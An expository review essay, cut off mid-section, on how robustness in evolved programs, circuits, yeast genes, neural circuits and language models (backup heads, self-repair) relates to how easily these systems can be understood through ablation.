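Adding inactive code helps a program spread, but so does shortening the working code, even if it makes the program somewhat less fit. In *Dynamics of Evolutionary Robustness*, Piszcz and Soule evolved programs to fit a mathematical function and found that the pressure for robustness drove the population away from the fittest programs towards ones that were less fit but tolerated more changes.

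If this account is right, selection for damage robustness makes the whole program longer but its mechanism shorter. A shorter mechanism may also work better on new inputs. Nordin and Banzhaf compare two programs that both turn 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 1, 4 and 9. One lists the four cases and returns 0 for anything else. The other computes x × x, which is shorter and continues the pattern. They also point out that a program can shorten its working code by moving a repeated block into a subroutine. The pressure that produces bloat could therefore also favour a kind of modularity, although they had only initial experimental support for this.

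Other explanations of bloat do not involve protection. *Fitness Causes Bloat* (Langdon and Poli, 1997) studied programs that guide an artificial ant along a trail. *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) summarises Langdon and Poli's argument that a search that has stopped finding improvements keeps finding new versions of its best program so far. These versions tend to be long because far more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour. Banzhaf and Bakurov also describe a theory that crossover produces many very short programs that work badly, and that selection raises the average length by removing them.

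These explanations are hard to separate because they all depend on selection, so they all fit the early finding that programs do not bloat when the search ignores fitness. Banzhaf and Bakurov found that programs grew larger when the search used more mutation and less crossover. They took this as support for the protection theory, since mutation seemed to do more damage than crossover in their experiments. But mutation may also have lengthened the programs directly by inserting random branches.

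### What remains after simplification

To find the working part of a tree, Banzhaf and Bakurov compute the output of every branch on all the training examples. When two branches give the same output on every example, their software replaces the longer one with the shorter one. For example, it can replace x + x + x with 3 × x even if the two are far apart in the tree.

They tried this on five prediction tasks, such as estimating how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream. Simplification made the average program two to three times shorter without changing its outputs, apart from rare rounding errors. When they also merged branches with similar but not identical outputs, programs became 10 to 20 times shorter. However, this made the best programs worse, and in one example it left a single node of little use. The smaller reduction is therefore a better estimate of how much of the code was unnecessary.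 Programs simplified without the additional merging still grew during evolution, but much more slowly than the originals.

Much longer runs produce far more clutter. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, evolved programs for up to 100,000 generations, and some grew to over 100 million nodes. The programs had six binary inputs and used only four logical functions. In one run, which ended when a tree reached the million-node limit, the working code averaged 497 nodes. It sat around the root, surrounded by large branches whose output never changed. For example, an AND of an input and its opposite always gives 0, and changes further down such a branch rarely have any effect.

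Langdon also checked whether the programs were robust because they contained spare copies of the solution. For several thousand generations of a typical run, trees contained on average almost exactly one branch that solved the whole task, and that branch was the tree itself. Complete spare copies therefore did not explain the robustness, though partial copies could have existed. Of the three reasons why a part may be dispensable, the main one here was that the part did nothing.

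Bloat makes a program both more robust to mutation and harder to read, but this is not the trade-off that the redundancy view describes, because software can remove much of the inactive code without changing what the program does. The working code may still be hard to understand, since a few hundred logical functions are a lot to follow, but the removed code does not cause that difficulty.

### Changes that never reach the output

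A change to working code can also disappear before it reaches the output, because most computing operations lose information. For example, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both equal 8. If a fault turns the first pair of numbers into the second, the sum stays the same, and the fault has no effect further up the tree.

Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021), in *Dissipative Polynomials*, traced this process in random arithmetic expressions of 25,001 nodes. In one expression, they replaced a single x with a 67-node formula. This changed the value there for 1,000 of the 1,001 test inputs, typically by about 1. Two levels up, a multiplication reduced the difference to about 0.0001. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so rounding at later steps removed the difference for more and more inputs. Nine levels above the change, 205 inputs gave exactly the original value, and after 113 levels all did.

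Nine of the ten changes tested had no effect on the output. The tenth, which was the closest to the root at 47 levels down, slightly altered the result for 26 inputs. Langdon (2022) reports in *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust* that deep changes also seldom affected the output of expressions with as many as 750,000 operations.

The same effect occurs in programs that use whole numbers, where rounding cannot explain it. For *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (2022), Langdon evolved ten trees to calculate the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The trees had between 771 and 131,159 nodes, 487,186 in total. He overwrote the value at every node with a random number, one node at a time, for each of 20 test cases. Of these 9,743,720 changes, 99.7% left the output unchanged. Adding 1 to each value instead had nearly the same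 result. The chance that a change still had an effect d levels further up the tree fell roughly as e^(−d/3) in some trees and e^(−d/5) in others, so 14 to 23 levels reduced it a hundredfold.

Some of this robustness comes from bloat. Langdon looked at the cases where the effect of adding 1 disappeared at the same place in all 20 tests. In a fifth of them, that place was a multiplication by zero, which makes everything on its other branch inactive. In almost all the rest, it was a function that returned a default value both before and after the change. The random expressions are better evidence that information loss protects working code, because they had not evolved and contained no zero constants.

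Human-written software also shows this effect. Langdon (2024), in *Deep Mutations have Little Impact*, mutated an image-processing program written in C. More than 53% of the mutants compiled and gave identical output. Excluding errors that the software detected, changes more than 30 nested functions deep almost never affected the output, even when they altered the program's internal data.

Langdon and colleagues conclude that information loss makes software robust but also makes bugs harder to find and fix. Here, robustness to damage conflicts with legibility as measured by ablation, because removing or altering a deep part reveals nothing about its role, even though no other part duplicates it. Information loss also limits auditability, because an auditor who sees only the outputs can miss a fault inside the program.

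The remedy is to check the program's internal values closer to the fault. Langdon estimated that a check no more than five to seven levels above the errors would catch most of them in the Fibonacci trees. Programmers already test small pieces of large programs separately, partly for this reason. Information loss can also shorten an explanation. Adding 1 to a value more than 31 levels down in the Fibonacci trees never affected the output, so an explanation of the output may be able to leave out most of the tree. However, Langdon changed only one value at a time, and replacing all the deeper branches at once might have a larger effect.

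Robustness of this kind can also stop evolution. If changes deep in a program have no effect, selection cannot favor good ones over bad ones. Langdon (2022) suggests that people who evolve software may need to avoid deep nesting. This would also leave fewer places where faults could go unnoticed.

### Circuits that are robust because they are small

Nicola Milano, Paolo Pagliuca and Stefano Nolfi tested Thompson's idea about small working cores more directly. In *Robustness, Evolvability and Phenotypic Complexity*, they evolved simulated circuits to compute 5-bit parity, which means outputting 1 if an even number of the five inputs are 1. Each circuit had 400 logic gates in 20 layers. The genome specified each gate's type and the sources of its two inputs, and one more gene specified which gate supplied the output. A gate counted as working if a chain of connections led from it to the output.

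They compared two methods of evolution. In the population method, 20 parents had one offspring each, and the best 20 of the 40 circuits became the next parents. This rewards robustness indirectly, because a parent that tolerates mutation is more likely to have offspring as good as itself. In the single-parent method, one circuit had ten offspring, and the best of the 11 became the next parent. A more robust offspring has no advantage over its siblings, because selection depends only on how well each circuit computes parity.

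Circuits from the population method looked robust, with 95.15% of single mutations neutral. But only about 10% of their gates were working, so most mutations hit the others. Across 600 circuits, robustness and the number of working gates had a correlation of −0.90, meaning that circuits with fewer working gates tended to be more robust. The team concluded that the circuits had become robust by using fewer gates, not by acquiring backups.

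The paper states that only 0.52% of mutations to working gates were neutral, which conflicts with its other figures. If that were true, and a tenth of the gates were working, nearly 10% of all mutations would have changed the circuit's performance, but only 4.85% did. If the other figures are right, the true value must be close to 50%, and 0.52 is probably a proportion that the paper printed as a percentage. In that case, idle gates still account for most of the robustness, but about half the mutations to working gates also made no difference. Some of those gates may have been connected to the output without influencing it.

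The small core reduces evolvability, the ability to improve through mutation. To estimate how much variety mutation could produce, the team made long series of neutral changes to each circuit and counted the different functions that its mutants computed. Circuits with more working gates produced more variety (correlation 0.89). A population that settles on small, robust circuits may therefore stop finding improvements. The table compares the two methods at their best settings. Except in the top row, it covers only runs that found a perfect circuit.

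| | 20 parents | Single parent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found a perfect circuit | 17 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Working gates in the first perfect circuit | 61.0 | 61.8 |
| Working gates at the end of the run | 48.9 | 44.8 |
| Offspring at least as good as the first perfect circuit | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Offspring at least as good as the parent at the end | 33.7% | 27.3% |
| Different functions reached from the first perfect circuit | 3,826 | 4,826 |
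| Different functions reached at the end | 2,618 | 2,211 |

The percentages for offspring are much lower than 95.15% because each offspring carried many mutations. In the population method, a mutation rate of 2% across 1,201 genes gives an average of about 24 mutations per offspring.

The table supports only part of the team's explanation. Within each method, circuits lost working gates, gained robustness and lost variety after solving the task. But size does not explain the difference between the methods, because their first perfect circuits had almost the same number of working gates. The mutation rate may explain some of the difference. The single-parent method worked best at a rate of 3%, and an offspring with more mutations is less likely to match its parent. If the team measured each method's robustness at its own rate, the population method's circuits may have been no more tolerant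 of a single mutation than the single-parent method's.

Circuits also shrank when they were not competing for robustness. Even in the population method, 1.59% of offspring had fewer working gates than their parents and 1.38% had more, so chance alone may slowly make circuits smaller. The team also designed a third method, in which 20 circuits evolved mostly separately. It solved the task in every run, slightly faster on average than the single-parent method, and produced the most robust circuits. Robustness therefore doesn't have to prevent evolution from finding a solution, especially if most of the robustness develops after the solution is found.

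On legibility, these circuits fit the view that robust systems are simpler. The more robust circuits had smaller mechanisms, and anyone could find the working gates by tracing the connections back from the output. The team did not test whether people could say what each gate was for. They also note that smaller mechanisms may not help against changes in the environment, which could favour larger circuits that compensate for disturbances.

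### Equally good circuits and readable programs

Robustness can vary even among circuits with the same function and the same number of available gates. Raman and Wagner (2010), in *The evolvability of programmable hardware*, sampled simulated circuits from a space of about 10⁴⁵. They changed one gate type or connection at a time and measured robustness as the fraction of changes that preserved the circuit's function. This fraction was typically more than half, but among circuits with nine gates, it was 0.272 for one and 0.753 for another.

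Unused gates explained only some of this variation, since circuits were also robust to changes in the gates they used. Raman and Wagner argue that the rest comes from how a circuit distributes computation among its gates and does not require redundant gates. If so, engineers could choose a more robust circuit without making it larger. But both circuits in their example came from the same nine-gate grid, so the more robust one could have used fewer of its gates. They also did not measure how easy the circuits were to understand, and a circuit that distributes its computation might be harder to explain than a fragile one of the same size.

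Raman and Wagner also found that long series of neutral changes connect very different circuits. Two nine-gate circuits that both shifted their inputs by one place differed in every gate and every connection. Knowing what a circuit computes therefore reveals little about how it does so. New functions kept appearing near the circuits along these routes, which is why they think robustness helps evolution. This is compatible with the parity experiments, because a population may lose that advantage if it gathers around the few most robust variants.

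Programs that people wrote to be understood can tolerate mutation too. Schulte and colleagues found that an average of 36.8% of mutations to human-written programs were neutral. They mutated only code that the tests ran, so unexecuted code cannot explain this result. They also tried to exclude trivial changes by counting variants only once if they compiled to the same instructions. A bubble sort, a simple sorting method written in 34 lines of C, had a robustness of about 27%.

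To find out why, they examined 35 neutral variants of the bubble sort by hand. All 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of the printed output, ten changed internal variables in ways that did not matter, and six did extra or repeated computation. The other seven included redundant conditions and a lost optimisation. Quicksort, another sorting method, can sort the left part of a list before or after the right part. Swapping these steps is neutral because the task does not require a particular order, even though both steps are necessary and neither has a backup.

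This kind of robustness has little to do with legibility, since a reader can follow the quicksort equally well in either order. Accumulated neutral changes could affect legibility, however. Schulte and colleagues applied up to 250 successive neutral mutations to a sorting program, and its variants became longer and more robust. When they rejected any variant longer than the original, robustness still rose slightly. They did not test whether the variants became harder to read, but after 250 random edits a program no longer has the order its author gave it.

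### Programs evolved by language models

In some newer systems, a language model replaces crossover and mutation. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, prompts its models to improve programs that have already scored well. Automatic tests score the new programs, and the best ones serve as examples for later rounds. Because the models learned from human-written code, the results can have meaningful names, comments and a familiar structure. Google DeepMind gave readability as one reason for using an AlphaEvolve program to schedule work in its data centres.

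Even when code is readable, it can be unclear why it works. An engineer might follow every line of a scheduling rule without knowing why one formula works better than another that looks just as sensible.

Google DeepMind's account of AlphaEvolve covers how well the programs perform, but not how many random mutations they tolerate. If the protection theory is right, these programs should bloat less than the trees in older experiments, because a language model does not cut programs at random points and inactive code therefore offers little protection against its edits. Leftover code could still build up if the score depends only on performance.

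Researchers could take programs from early and late in a search and run the mutation test that Schulte and colleagues used. Repeating the test after removing inactive code would show how much of the tolerance to mutation came from the working code. They could then ask programmers to predict the outputs of equally good programs on new inputs, and see whether the more tolerant programs were harder to predict.

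## Redundancy in cells and nervous systems

Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, and under favorable laboratory conditions it can survive the deletion of most of them, one at a time. Biologists often attribute this to backups. For example, *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* cites it as a sign of "the large number of functional redundancies" in the cell. If most of these genes have backups, deleting one at a time should reveal little about what each does. But evolved programs and circuits can tolerate most mutations without having many backups, so yeast's tolerance may not come from backups either. Where a cell does have them, better experiments may still show what they do.

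### Degeneracy and how to measure it

Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally brought the term "degeneracy" into cell biology in 2001, according to *A probabilistic and context-dependent cell culture modelling framework for regulatory toxicology*. One of the paper's examples is ATP, the molecule that powers most work in a cell. Cells can make ATP by glycolysis or by oxidative phosphorylation, which have different steps and by-products. The two processes can replace each other only in some conditions. Yeast that has lost oxidative phosphorylation can still grow on sugar, but not on ethanol, which glycolysis cannot use.

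In 1999 Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed a way to measure redundancy and degeneracy from the effects that parts have on a system's output. An experimenter injects random noise into a set of parts and calculates the mutual information between those parts and the output, which is the number of bits that the state of one reveals about the other. Let I(k) be the average for all sets of k parts, in a system of n parts. Then

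redundancy R = n × I(1) − I(n)

degeneracy D = the sum, for k from 1 to n, of I(k) − (k/n) × I(n)

R is high if what each part conveys on its own adds up to much more than the parts convey together. D is high if small sets of parts convey more than their proportional share of what the whole system conveys.

Four light switches can show the difference. Flipping a switch toggles every lamp it controls, like the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase. The noise sets the chosen switches to random positions and leaves the others unchanged.

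| Wiring | I(1) | I(2) | I(3) | I(4) | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four lamps, one switch each | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One lamp, controlled by all four switches | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Two lamps: one switch for the left, one for the right, two for both | 1 | 1.83 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.83 |

The two-lamp system has less redundancy than the one-lamp system but more degeneracy. If any one of its switches breaks, the other three can still produce every combination of lamps, so removing a switch doesn't show its role, though flipping it does. Ay and Krakauer make this distinction in their mathematical account of robustness in biological networks, measuring a part's causal contribution separately from the effect of removing it.

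The scores depend only on what the parts do, not on how they are built, so even four identical switches get a degeneracy score of 1.5. The scores also become hard to compute for larger systems, because the number of sets grows from 15 for four parts to about 10³⁰ for a hundred. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* therefore uses randomly chosen sets of each size.

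Degeneracy could support a modified redundancy view, in which overlapping parts rather than identical copies make systems both robust and hard to follow. *Degeneracy*, a theoretical paper, argues that degeneracy contributes to robustness and increases a system's hierarchical complexity, but acknowledges that some of its claims need more research. Greater hierarchical complexity does not necessarily make a system less legible, since a hierarchy can make the system easier to describe.

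### What yeast deletions reveal

*Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* recounts that a consortium of laboratories released a collection of yeast strains in 2002, each lacking one gene. Only about 1,000 genes are essential in standard conditions, with plenty of food and a mild temperature. But in 2008, Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues grew the strains in many chemical and environmental conditions and found that nearly every gene matters under some kind of stress.

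This result weakens the claim that dispensable genes are spare copies. If another gene could fully replace the missing one in every condition, no stress would have exposed the loss. Many genes seem dispensable in the flask because cells have little need for them there. Some genes may still have partial backups, but the stress tests alone cannot identify them.

To find out which genes cover for one another, researchers delete them in pairs. *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2016) describes more than 23 million yeast double mutants covering 5,416 genes. For essential genes, which yeast cannot live without, the researchers mostly used mutant versions that still worked partially at a chosen temperature. They compared each double mutant's growth with a prediction, usually the product of the two single mutants'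 growth rates. If one mutation reduces growth to 0.9 of normal and another to 0.8, the prediction is 0.72. A double mutant that grows at 0.3 shows a negative interaction, and one that grows at 0.8 shows a positive one.

Costanzo and colleagues found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones. In about 10,000 cases, yeast could survive the loss of either of two genes but not both. They estimate that about 3,300 genes beyond the original 1,000, which is most of the dispensable genes, become essential when the cell carries a particular second mutation.

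Few of a gene's interaction partners can be copies of it, because the average gene has about 100 negative interactions and no yeast gene has anything close to 100 duplicates. Many of the interactions connect different groups of proteins, so the redundancy comes more from different mechanisms that can do the same job than from copies of one mechanism.

Some negative interactions do not involve backup. Costanzo and colleagues found that negative interactions were unusually common within 35 of the 44 protein complexes (groups of proteins that work as a unit) made mostly of essential proteins. Impairing two proteins in the same essential complex can do more harm than the product of their separate effects would predict. Complexes made mostly of nonessential proteins more often showed positive interactions, probably because losing one protein had already disabled the complex, so losing another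 made little difference.

True duplicates are harder to study with double mutants. Genes from families with overlapping functions had fewer interactions than average, and Costanzo and colleagues expect that triple mutants will be needed to reveal their interactions. The 5,416 genes form about 15 million pairs but 26 billion triples, so the redundancy view is right that duplication can greatly increase the number of experiments needed.

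Double mutants can show which genes work together, as well as which are backups. Each gene has a profile, the full list of its positive and negative interactions, and genes that work together tend to have similar profiles. By grouping similar profiles, Costanzo and colleagues used growth measurements alone to recover a hierarchy of protein complexes and pathways within larger processes, and of those processes within compartments such as the nucleus. Most earlier reports of legible modules came from systems that people had designed or pushed towards modularity, whereas yeast evolved without anyone selecting for legibility.

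The profiles also predicted the roles of individual genes. Biologists already knew that yeast dies without the gene now called IPA1, but not what the gene did. Its profile resembled those of genes that help finish messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene's instructions. When Costanzo and colleagues impaired IPA1, the cells made widespread errors in that process. This case is a problem for the argument from necessity, because it shows that biologists can know a cell dies without a part and still not know what the part does.

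Six other poorly understood genes had similar profiles, which suggested that they formed a pathway. Earlier work had shown that yeast needs these genes to grow well in the cold and under high pressure. Their interactions also suggested that they help transport certain amino acids, and mutants in the pathway did take up less phenylalanine, one of those amino acids.

About 1,000 of the genes had few interactions and uninformative profiles. Costanzo and colleagues used one genetic background and one set of conditions, so tests in others may reveal more. A profile shows which process a gene belongs to, but not the chemistry of what it does there. Single deletions miss many gene roles in yeast because of backup. Other deletion experiments can reveal these roles, and the main obstacle is the number of experiments required.

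### When a mutant compensates

Deleting larger combinations of genes does not solve the problem of genetic compensation, in which a mutant adjusts the activity of other genes that partly make up for the missing one. Andrea Rossi and colleagues reported a well-known example in zebrafish in 2015. When they blocked production of a protein called Egfl7 in normal embryos, many developed serious blood vessel defects, but most embryos with a harmful mutation in the gene for Egfl7 did not. Only the mutants had increased the activity of related genes.

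The mutation changed the system being studied, so an experimenter who saw only the mutants might wrongly conclude that the gene does little in a normal fish, or that a backup normally works alongside it. Researchers can detect such a change by measuring the activity of other genes after a deletion, or by disabling the gene's product quickly and comparing the results.

Nervous systems can adjust in a similar way. Neurons have ion channels, which are pores that let charged particles through the cell membrane. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) cite experiments in which researchers altered the production of one type of channel and the density of other types changed to compensate. Such adjustments can work only if several combinations of channels produce similar behaviour. Prinz and colleagues simulated a small neural circuit to find out how many combinations produce similar behaviour.

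### The same rhythm from different circuits

The nervous system that controls a lobster's stomach produces a repeating pattern called the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts of signals in a fixed order. Prinz and colleagues represented each type with one model neuron and connected these model neurons with seven synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. They tried every combination of five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, which produced 20,250,000 circuits.

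About 20% of the circuits fired in roughly the right pattern. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, based on recordings from 99 lobsters, which required 15 features of the rhythm to fall within the normal range. Of the original circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) passed, and these included every combination of model neurons. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength tested, from zero to a level that almost completely controlled the receiving neuron. The seventh was weak in nearly all the successful circuits, as it is in real lobsters.

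Each animal has only one of these circuits, so they are not backups for one another. The simulations show that even detailed knowledge of a circuit's output reveals little about its internal settings. Almost 98% of combinations failed, so the settings cannot vary independently. An explanation has to describe how the settings balance one another, and a list of average values from many lobsters might describe a circuit that doesn't work.

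How legible the model is depends on the level of description. A person can easily follow its wiring diagram, which has only three neurons. The diagram also explains some failures. In certain circuits, two types of neuron fired in the wrong order because the one that should have fired first received mostly slow inhibition, while the other received mostly fast inhibition. But Prinz and colleagues found no obvious explanation for many other circuits, including some with identical synapses but very different rhythms.

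Circuits that behave alike can also differ in how well they withstand changes. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 models with similar pyloric rhythms but different settings. Either the seven synapses or the 27 settings for currents inside the neurons were changed randomly by up to 100%. Every model tolerated changes to its synapses better than changes to those currents, but the amount of change that disrupted the rhythm varied from model to model. Removing a channel may therefore affect two lobsters differently even if they have the same rhythm.

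This is a separate source of difficulty from redundancy. Even if no circuit had redundant parts, many mechanisms could still produce the same behaviour, and an investigator would have to measure the individual animal to know which one it used.

### Adaptation by integral feedback

Bacteria provide the best biological evidence for the opposite view, that robust systems can be easier to understand. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs and occasionally tumbles to change direction. *Non-monotonic Response to Monotonic Stimulus* explains that a sudden increase in an attractive chemical makes the cell tumble much less often at first, but the tumbling rate then returns almost to its original level. This adaptation lets the cell respond to the next change whatever the background concentration.

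In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues argued that the bacterium achieves this through integral feedback, a method engineers also use in cruise control. A mechanism could instead rely on fine-tuning, with a correction of exactly the right size for each concentration, but any change in the amounts of the cell's proteins would then make those corrections wrong.

In a simplified version, the activity of the cell's receptors is y = m − u. The attractant, u, lowers the activity, and chemical tags on the receptors, m, raise it. The tags change at the rate

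dm/dt = k(y₀ − y)

where y₀ is the target activity and k sets the speed of the correction. The tags accumulate while activity is too low and disappear while it is too high, so their number is a running total, or integral, of past errors. They stop changing only when y equals y₀, whatever the values of u and k. If the attractant suddenly increases by s, the activity t seconds later is y₀ − s × e^(−kt). Doubling k halves the time this takes but does not affect the final activity.

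The mechanism provides condition robustness, because the cell keeps working at different concentrations of attractant. It also tolerates changes in k, though in real bacteria the amounts of some enzymes affect the target itself. But it provides little robustness to the loss of a part. A cell without the enzyme that adds the tags could not bring its activity back up, which would give an experimenter a good clue to the enzyme's role. The mechanism does very well by the strictest measure of legibility, since a single equation predicts how the cell will behave at untested concentrations.

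In 2009, Ma and colleagues investigated whether other mechanisms could do the same job. They considered networks of three proteins, each of which could activate, inhibit or ignore each of the three, including itself. That gives nine possible links with three options each, or 3⁹ = 19,683 networks. *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation*, which used the same set, reports that only 16,038 of them have a path from the input to the output.

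According to *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches*, Ma and colleagues simulated each network with 10,000 sets of reaction rates. To count as adapting, a network's output had to change at first by more than the input did, then settle at a level that differed from its original level by less than a tenth of the input change. Only 395 networks adapted robustly, and all belonged to two families. In one, a protein detects the output's departure from its target and corrects it through negative feedback. In the other, called incoherent feedforward, the input pushes the output in opposite directions along two paths, whose effects eventually balance. *Bayesian model discovery for reverse-engineering biochemical networks from data* describes a later search with a different method, which favoured simple networks and found 31 of the 395, including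 examples from both families.

Two families are much easier to learn than 395 separate networks, but robustness may not be the only reason there are so few. *Non-monotonic Response to Monotonic Stimulus* uses a theorem to show that any network whose output rises and then falls after a lasting increase in input must contain negative feedback or incoherent feedforward, whether or not the network is robust. The task therefore accounts for these basic features, and robustness narrows down how a network can combine them. It is also unclear whether larger networks would fall into so few families, since there are already about 43 million possible networks with four proteins.

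Identifying the family also leaves many details open. *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems* explains that a typical adaptation curve provides information about only four combinations of a model's settings, which correspond to the speed, duration, height and precision of the response. A model with more than four settings could fit the same curve in many ways, as in the lobster circuit. Here, though, integral feedback gives a reason why the exact settings often don't matter.

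### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

If biologists' methods fail on a system with little redundancy, redundancy cannot be the only reason they find brains hard to understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried such methods on the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers designed the chip and understand it fully, from its overall organisation to its individual transistors. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that gave them complete access to the chip's wiring and activity while it started up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

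They first disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. The other 385 each affected one or two games. A transistor that affected only Donkey Kong would belong to some general component, such as a circuit for adding numbers, that the other games happened not to need in the same way, though a naive investigator might call it a "Donkey Kong transistor".

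The 1,565 harmless removals are not good evidence of backup either. The tests covered only the start of three games, so many transistors may not have been used, like yeast genes that aren't needed in favorable lab conditions. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would be more informative if researchers could make the chip repeat one operation, such as addition.

Their other methods removed nothing, so spare parts could not have masked the results in the same way:

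- Wiring: an earlier analysis of part of the chip had grouped its transistors into types by their connections. The groups reflected some real features of the design, but did not explain how the processor worked.
- Activity: some transistors switched on more often for pixels of a particular brightness, although none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording show was directly involved in setting brightness.
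- Influence between regions: a statistical method correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect another storage unit called the accumulator. But in one game it missed the influence in the opposite direction.
- Overall patterns: a method that summarised the activity of all the transistors found signals related to the chip's clock and to reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording recognised these signals because they already knew the design.

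The failure of single removals to show what transistors do is the result most relevant to the redundancy view. The 1,560 transistors that every game needed had no effective backup in these tests, but, as with IPA1, knowing that they were necessary did not explain what they did. The missing knowledge was the digital abstraction and the larger units built on it, which an engineering student learns before looking at the transistors.

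The chip also counts against the claim that opacity comes only from evolution or training, since people designed it with clear modules and these methods still failed on it. Other methods might do better on the same chip, and Jonas and Kording propose using processors to test them.

They also warn against generalising too freely from a chip to a brain. A brain has many kinds of neuron, changes with experience and can sometimes shift a function from a damaged region to another one. These differences may make redundancy a much larger obstacle in the brain than in the processor. But blaming redundancy for making the brain hard to understand requires evidence that the brain's functions become clear once an experimenter accounts for the backups, and the processor shows that they might not.

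## Self-repair in neural networks and the limits of ablation

When an experimenter removes one part of a language model, later parts often contribute differently, and the output barely changes. The model can seem to reorganise itself, which a microprocessor does not do when it loses a transistor. This self-repair is a form of robustness to damage, and it can make ablation misleading.

### Units that seem to have a clear meaning

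Some of the earlier evidence comes from image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed increasing numbers of randomly chosen units from trained networks and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. Networks that had memorised images with shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than networks that had learned from correct labels. Among 200 networks with the same layout, trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

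Morcos and colleagues reasoned that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to matter. On this account, the better networks were robust because they had learned simpler solutions. Thompson similarly suggested that evolved circuits tolerate mutations by using fewer cells.

They also asked whether the units that are easiest to name are the most important. They scored each unit's selectivity as (a − b)/(a + b), where a is its average activation for the class that activates it most and b is its average for all other classes. A unit that responds only to dogs scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to everything scores 0. Removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing others. In a network that classified small photographs, removing them tended to do less harm, and the correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.43.

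One comparison in the same paper comes close to testing the redundancy view. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, made networks more tolerant of ablation and their units less selective, so fewer units had an obvious role. But batch normalisation may have caused the two effects separately, and the less selective units carried more information about the classes.

These results also depend on removing units one at a time. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that redundancy can make such tests misleading, and cites a study in which removing units cumulatively suggested that selective units did help. Researchers later changed selectivity directly during training. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), raising selectivity, which makes units easier to name, increased adversarial robustness, while lowering it increased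 resistance to naturally occurring disturbances (condition robustness).

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

In the best-known case of backup in a language model, GPT-2 Small has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured performance as the correct name's logit minus the other name's. The difference averaged 3.56 and was positive 99.3% of the time.

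They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. Two more make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

Wang and colleagues then disabled all three name movers at once, and the margin fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to supply the name. The team called the eight most influential of these backup name movers. Four closely resembled the originals, two copied both names equally, and the last two mainly copied the subject of the sentence. Since these heads differ in what they do, this is closer to degeneracy than to simple redundancy.

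Backup also means that a faithful circuit can be an incomplete explanation. The circuit's 26 heads reproduced 87% of the model's margin with all other heads disabled. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when the same heads are removed from both. Their circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups with the same role. But they also searched for the worst case and found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 logits apart, or 87% of the original margin.

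They guessed that the backups came from dropout during training, which rewards a network for coping with losses.

### How much of the lost effect returns

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. Their method relies on the transformer's residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. The model computes its logits from the final total, so an experimenter can calculate a layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the chosen word. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the experimenter removes the layer and lets all later layers respond.

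The total effect should usually be the larger of the two, since later layers also lose an input they may need. On factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, McGrath and colleagues often found the reverse. In one example, removing the attention heads of layer 18 led those of layer 20 to contribute much more. The later MLP layers, blocks of neurons between the attention layers, normally lowered the leading answer's logit, but lowered it less after the ablation. Around the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

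Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the difference between the change in the logit and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3.

Self-repair appeared in many later layers of several models, but it did not restore a fixed percentage of the lost effect. The amount varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcorrected, leaving the correct word's logit higher than before the ablation. For some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted the effect of ablation.

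### What brings the effect back

Part of the repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before it computes the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the logit as

(S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect)

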